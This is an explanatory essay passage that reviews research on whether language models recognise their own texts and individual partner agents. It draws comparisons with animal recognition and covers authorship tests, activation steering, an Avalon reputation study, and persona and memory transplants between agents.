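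According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Belugas Can Recognize Themselves in Mirrors*, Kohda suspects that any animal that can recognise other individuals can probably recognise itself. Rhesus monkeys are a problem for this idea because Adachi and Hampton's monkeys connected their companions' voices with photographs of those companions, but the species fails the ordinary mark test. Either an animal can recognise others without recognising itself, or the mark test gives a false negative for these monkeys.

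### Ten models asked who wrote what

A language model has no face to mark for a mirror test, so researchers show it texts and ask which ones it wrote. Early results conflicted. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that several models had some ability to pick out summaries they had written. That same year, Davidson and colleagues found that models choosing among several answers tended to pick the one they judged best, whether or not they had written it.

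*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. All ten models then judged all the texts.

In one task, a model had to choose a text's author from a list of the ten models. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time for both short and long texts, and guessing would give 10%. They attributed 94% of the short texts and 98% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. Four models gave their reasoning, in which they often described a few well-known model families as top-tier and credited them with the better writing. This resembles the preference for quality that Davidson and colleagues found.

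GPT-5 made a more specific mistake when it attributed a text to Claude based on the phrase "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written the text, and it used "not merely" more than any other model in the study. GPT-5 had detected a distinctive cue but linked it to the wrong individual.

In the other task, a model only had to say whether it had written a text. It had written one text in ten, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. Average accuracy was 82% for short texts and 72% for long ones, and Bai and colleagues treat scores below 90% as failures of self-recognition.

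That standard can hide a real ability. Suppose a model claims 60% of its own texts and 30% of everyone else's:

accuracy = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.69

This model does far worse than one that always answers "no", yet it claims its own texts twice as often as others'. In signal detection theory, its *d*′ is about 0.8. Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of its own texts that a model claims with the share of its claims that are correct. All their models scored below 0.30, and this one would score 0.28. The yes-or-no results therefore do not rule out a moderate ability to tell the texts apart. Comparing how often each model claimed its own texts with how often it claimed other models' texts would be a better test.

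### Unable to recognise or reluctant to claim

In the yes-or-no task, GPT-5 almost never answered "yes" when asked whether it had written a text. In one case its reasoning included the statement that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". GPT-5 may have a high threshold for answering "yes", much as a tolerant bird has a high threshold for attacking. GLM 4.5, by contrast, answered "yes" for nearly half of all the texts. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress self-recognition so that the models would not appear conscious.

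Some models also had trouble with their own names. When Bai and colleagues asked the models who they were, GLM 4.5 called itself Claude half the time, while the others always named the right family. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name because it had no record of such a model. Such a model could recognise its own style perfectly and still fail to choose its name from a list. Researchers could avoid the problem by replacing the names with unlabelled samples of each model's writing and asking which sample has the same author as the text in question.

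A simpler remedy is to show a model two texts and tell it that it wrote one of them, so that it has to choose even if it rarely claims authorship. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work in which models did well with pairs but badly with single texts. They then tested three small models on single texts, mixing each model's own texts with those of people or other models. The models' average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%, compared with 50% for guessing.

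A score well below 50% can be evidence of discrimination. Qwen3-8B was right only 33% of the time when the other texts came from ChatGPT. If the two kinds of text were equally common and every text received a yes or a no, Qwen identified ChatGPT's texts as its own about 34 percentage points more often than it did its own texts. It distinguished the two groups in the unexpected direction, as did the winter wrens that responded more strongly to neighbours than to strangers. A preference for better writing could produce this result.

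Zhou and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity differed between a model's own texts and other texts. They built a classifier that used this difference to identify who had written a text, then altered the model's internal state so that it would give the classifier's answer. Accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%. The improvement shows that the activity contained information about authorship, but the researchers' classifier, rather than the models, put it to use. The activity also distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's, so much of the information may concern style in general. A better hint of self-recognition is that, when the text came with a question about authorship, the activity for a model's own texts separated more clearly from the rest, while the difference between human and ChatGPT texts became less clear.

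Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found a direction in the internal activity of a small Llama model that affected its claims about authorship. As Zhou and colleagues explain, pushing the activity one way along this direction made the model claim to have written a text, and pushing it the other way made the model deny it, whoever the author was. In signal detection terms, this moves the model's threshold without raising its *d*′.

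The same technique could help to distinguish inability from reluctance. Researchers could push a model that rarely claims texts as its own until it claims about half of all texts, then check whether it mainly claims those it wrote. If so, reluctance was hiding its ability to recognise them. If it claims its own texts no more often than other texts, reluctance was not the only problem.

### Style, quality and familiarity

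A pass needs to be interpreted as carefully as a failure, because a model could pass without recognising itself. A model can usually predict its own text easily, since the text follows its habits, so it could pass by claiming whatever text it finds familiar, just as animals can pass a neighbour test by ignoring familiar songs. If it were the best writer in the test, it could also pass by choosing the better text.

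The table shows three pairs of texts that would help to distinguish between these explanations. In each pair, the model must identify the text it wrote.

| What the model relies on | Its own weak answer, or a better one by another model | Its own text, or a famous passage it knows by heart | Its own text, or a perfect imitation of its style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | The other model's | Probably the famous passage | Guesses |
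| Ease of prediction | Its own | The famous passage | Guesses |
| Its usual style | Its own | Its own | Guesses |
| A record of having written the text | Its own | Its own | Its own |

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports a version of the famous-passage test that used single texts, run on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence news summaries. For well-known texts such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, the probability was close to zero. The model could predict these texts very easily, so ease of prediction alone cannot explain its answers.

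However, the model was about as confident that it had written summaries by the base model from which Meta developed it as it was for its own summaries. It seems to recognise texts that it could have written, which is class-level recognition. Similarly, skylarks accept a stranger's song once it contains enough local phrases.

G. then instructed the model to write as 22 different characters. When asked as the Assistant, its normal character, the model gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 that it had written the pirate's. The same network had written both. The low probability for the pirate's summaries was a bad error if "self" means the network, but correct if it means the Assistant character.

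To find out what the answers depended on, G. measured the model's entropy, its average uncertainty about each next piece of text as it read. Let *H* be this entropy when the model reads a character's summary, either as the Assistant or as the character who wrote it:

gap = *H*(as the Assistant) − *H*(as the character)

The larger the gap, the less likely the Assistant was to claim the text, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 characters. When the model judged texts while playing a distinctive character such as the pirate, the best predictor of its answers was instead how uncertain the pirate was about a text compared with the Assistant. G. suggests that the model is roughly applying Bayes' rule, by comparing how probable the text would be if it were the author with how probable it would be if someone else were, by default the Assistant. This would explain why the model can find a text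 familiar without claiming to have written it, since a text that is easy to predict is no evidence of authorship if someone else would be just as likely to write it. G.'s evidence is only correlational, because the experiments did not identify the internal process that makes the comparison.

No reader can use style to tell a text from a perfect imitation of it. Two copies of the same model are like the inbred mice that could not tell one another's odours apart. To tell its own text from a copy's, a model would need a record of having written it, and a model that is given the text in a new conversation normally has no such record.

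Within a single conversation, a model may be able to recognise its own words. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it did not belong, then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test and also added the model's internal activity pattern for bread to its processing before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as its own and intentional.

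The word was the same both times, so its quality, style or familiarity can't explain the change. The model must have relied partly on its own earlier internal state. In the second version its answer was wrong, because it had never chosen the word. Even an answer that draws on a record of the model's earlier state can therefore be a false positive. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. This is further evidence that reluctance can hide an ability.

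### Partners known by name

Language models increasingly work in groups, where an agent may need to remember which partner kept its word. Ellawela (2026) studied this in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* using the game Avalon, in which a "good" majority tries to complete missions while an "evil" minority secretly sabotages them. Before each mission, one player proposes a team and everyone votes on it.

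In the main experiment, five agents called Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, played 50 games. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote comments about one another, which they received in later games. By the twentieth game, Alice and Diana had collected the most favourable descriptions, and Bob and Eve the fewest. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana were on approved teams 46% more often than Bob and Eve. The agents also gave past behaviour as a reason for their choices. In one game, Eve preferred Alice and Bob for the first mission, saying they had usually played more conservatively.

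This looks like individual recognition by Tibbetts and Dale's definition, because each agent connects a distinctive cue with information about one partner, but the experimenter supplied the cue. Every message came with its sender's name, the names stayed the same across games, and the memory kept separate comments under each name, so an agent only had to match "Bob" in the game with "Bob" in its notes. Agents in many simulations of animals get the same help.

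The reputations may not have reflected lasting differences between the players either. The five agents used the same model, and roles were assigned at random in each game, so having a good role in one game did not make Alice more likely to have one in the next. The agents also knew the roles when they wrote their comments. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. A player could therefore earn a good reputation partly by drawing good roles early.

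A researcher could test what the agents recognise by swapping two of their names. After 20 games, the agents called Alice and Eve exchange names, while the other three keep their notes. If those three trust the new Alice as much as the old one, they are relying on the name. If their trust moves to the agent now called Eve, they have recognised something about how it plays. They might also become suspicious of both, as the horses did when a companion's voice did not match the body they had just seen, which would suggest that they had connected each name with a way of playing.

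The test would be harder for the agents without names. Each player could receive a random number at the start of every game, and an agent would have to match its four partners with its notes. An agent that guessed at random, using each name once, would get one partner right on average and all four right once in 24 attempts. The researcher would need to delete remarks that could give a player away, such as "as I said last game". The players should also differ in some lasting way, such as the model they run on, because otherwise their memories might be the only thing to recognise. For a strict test of individual recognition, at least two players should have equally good reputations, so that an agent could not succeed just by sorting its partners into trustworthy and untrustworthy.

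This test would still be needed if two agents formed a lasting partnership. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), 50 agents communicated freely on three simulated social platforms. The researchers ran the same world ten times from the same starting point, so agents could not carry over what they had learned about a partner from one run to the next. Even so, some of the same pairs became regular partners in several runs. Pairs that did so in at least four runs were 1.9 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict. Two agents can therefore keep pairing up because of how they come across to each other, without remembering that they have met before. This result comes from only one combination of model and characters.

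### When memory moves to another agent

Each of the 50 agents had a persona (a fixed description of its character) and a memory that it wrote for itself. Alisch and colleagues created an additional agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, and its answers to a set of personality tests were far from the other agents' answers. They then replaced either the persona or the memory of 20 ordinary agents with that of the authoritarian agent and tested them again.

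Each change moved the recipients about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent, with memory moving them slightly further than persona. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be separate shares of a personality. The authoritarian agent had written its own memory, so that memory presumably carried much of its persona. All 20 recipients had the same donor, so a less extreme character might produce a different balance.

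In another experiment, two agents exchanged their memories and the state of their current conversations, then continued acting in the simulated world. From its next turn, each behaved like the agent whose memory it had received. A partner that identified them by name would expect the wrong behaviour from both.

It is unclear which of the two agents the partner should recognise. Both run on the same model, so the network cannot be used to tell them apart. If an individual is its persona, each agent is still the same individual but has the other's memories. If an individual is its memory, each agent has become the other individual. When asked who wrote yesterday's messages, an agent with a transplanted memory might claim the donor's as its own. Whether that is a mistake in self-recognition also depends on how an individual is defined.

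In practice, a partner should track whatever carries the information it needs. If Alice promised Bob a favour and noted the promise in her memory, Bob should look for the agent that now has that memory. If Bob only wants to know who tends to be harsh, the experiment suggests that he should consider both persona and memory.

Copying raises a harder problem than swapping. Csibra proposed to test whether horses understand that a companion cannot be in two places at once. But an agent can be in two places at once if someone has copied its memory and persona. Two agents could then remember making the promise to Bob and have an equal claim to be the Alice who made it.

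Researchers could still test whether Bob keeps track of individual agents. Suppose they copy Alice, run both copies under new names, and tell Bob this. One copy then betrays him. If Bob recognises only a persona or a style, he should become equally wary of both. If he keeps a record of each continuing agent, he should expect both to remember the promise, but he should hold the betrayal mainly against the copy that committed it. He might reasonably become a little warier of the other copy too, since whatever led the first to betray him is probably present in the second.
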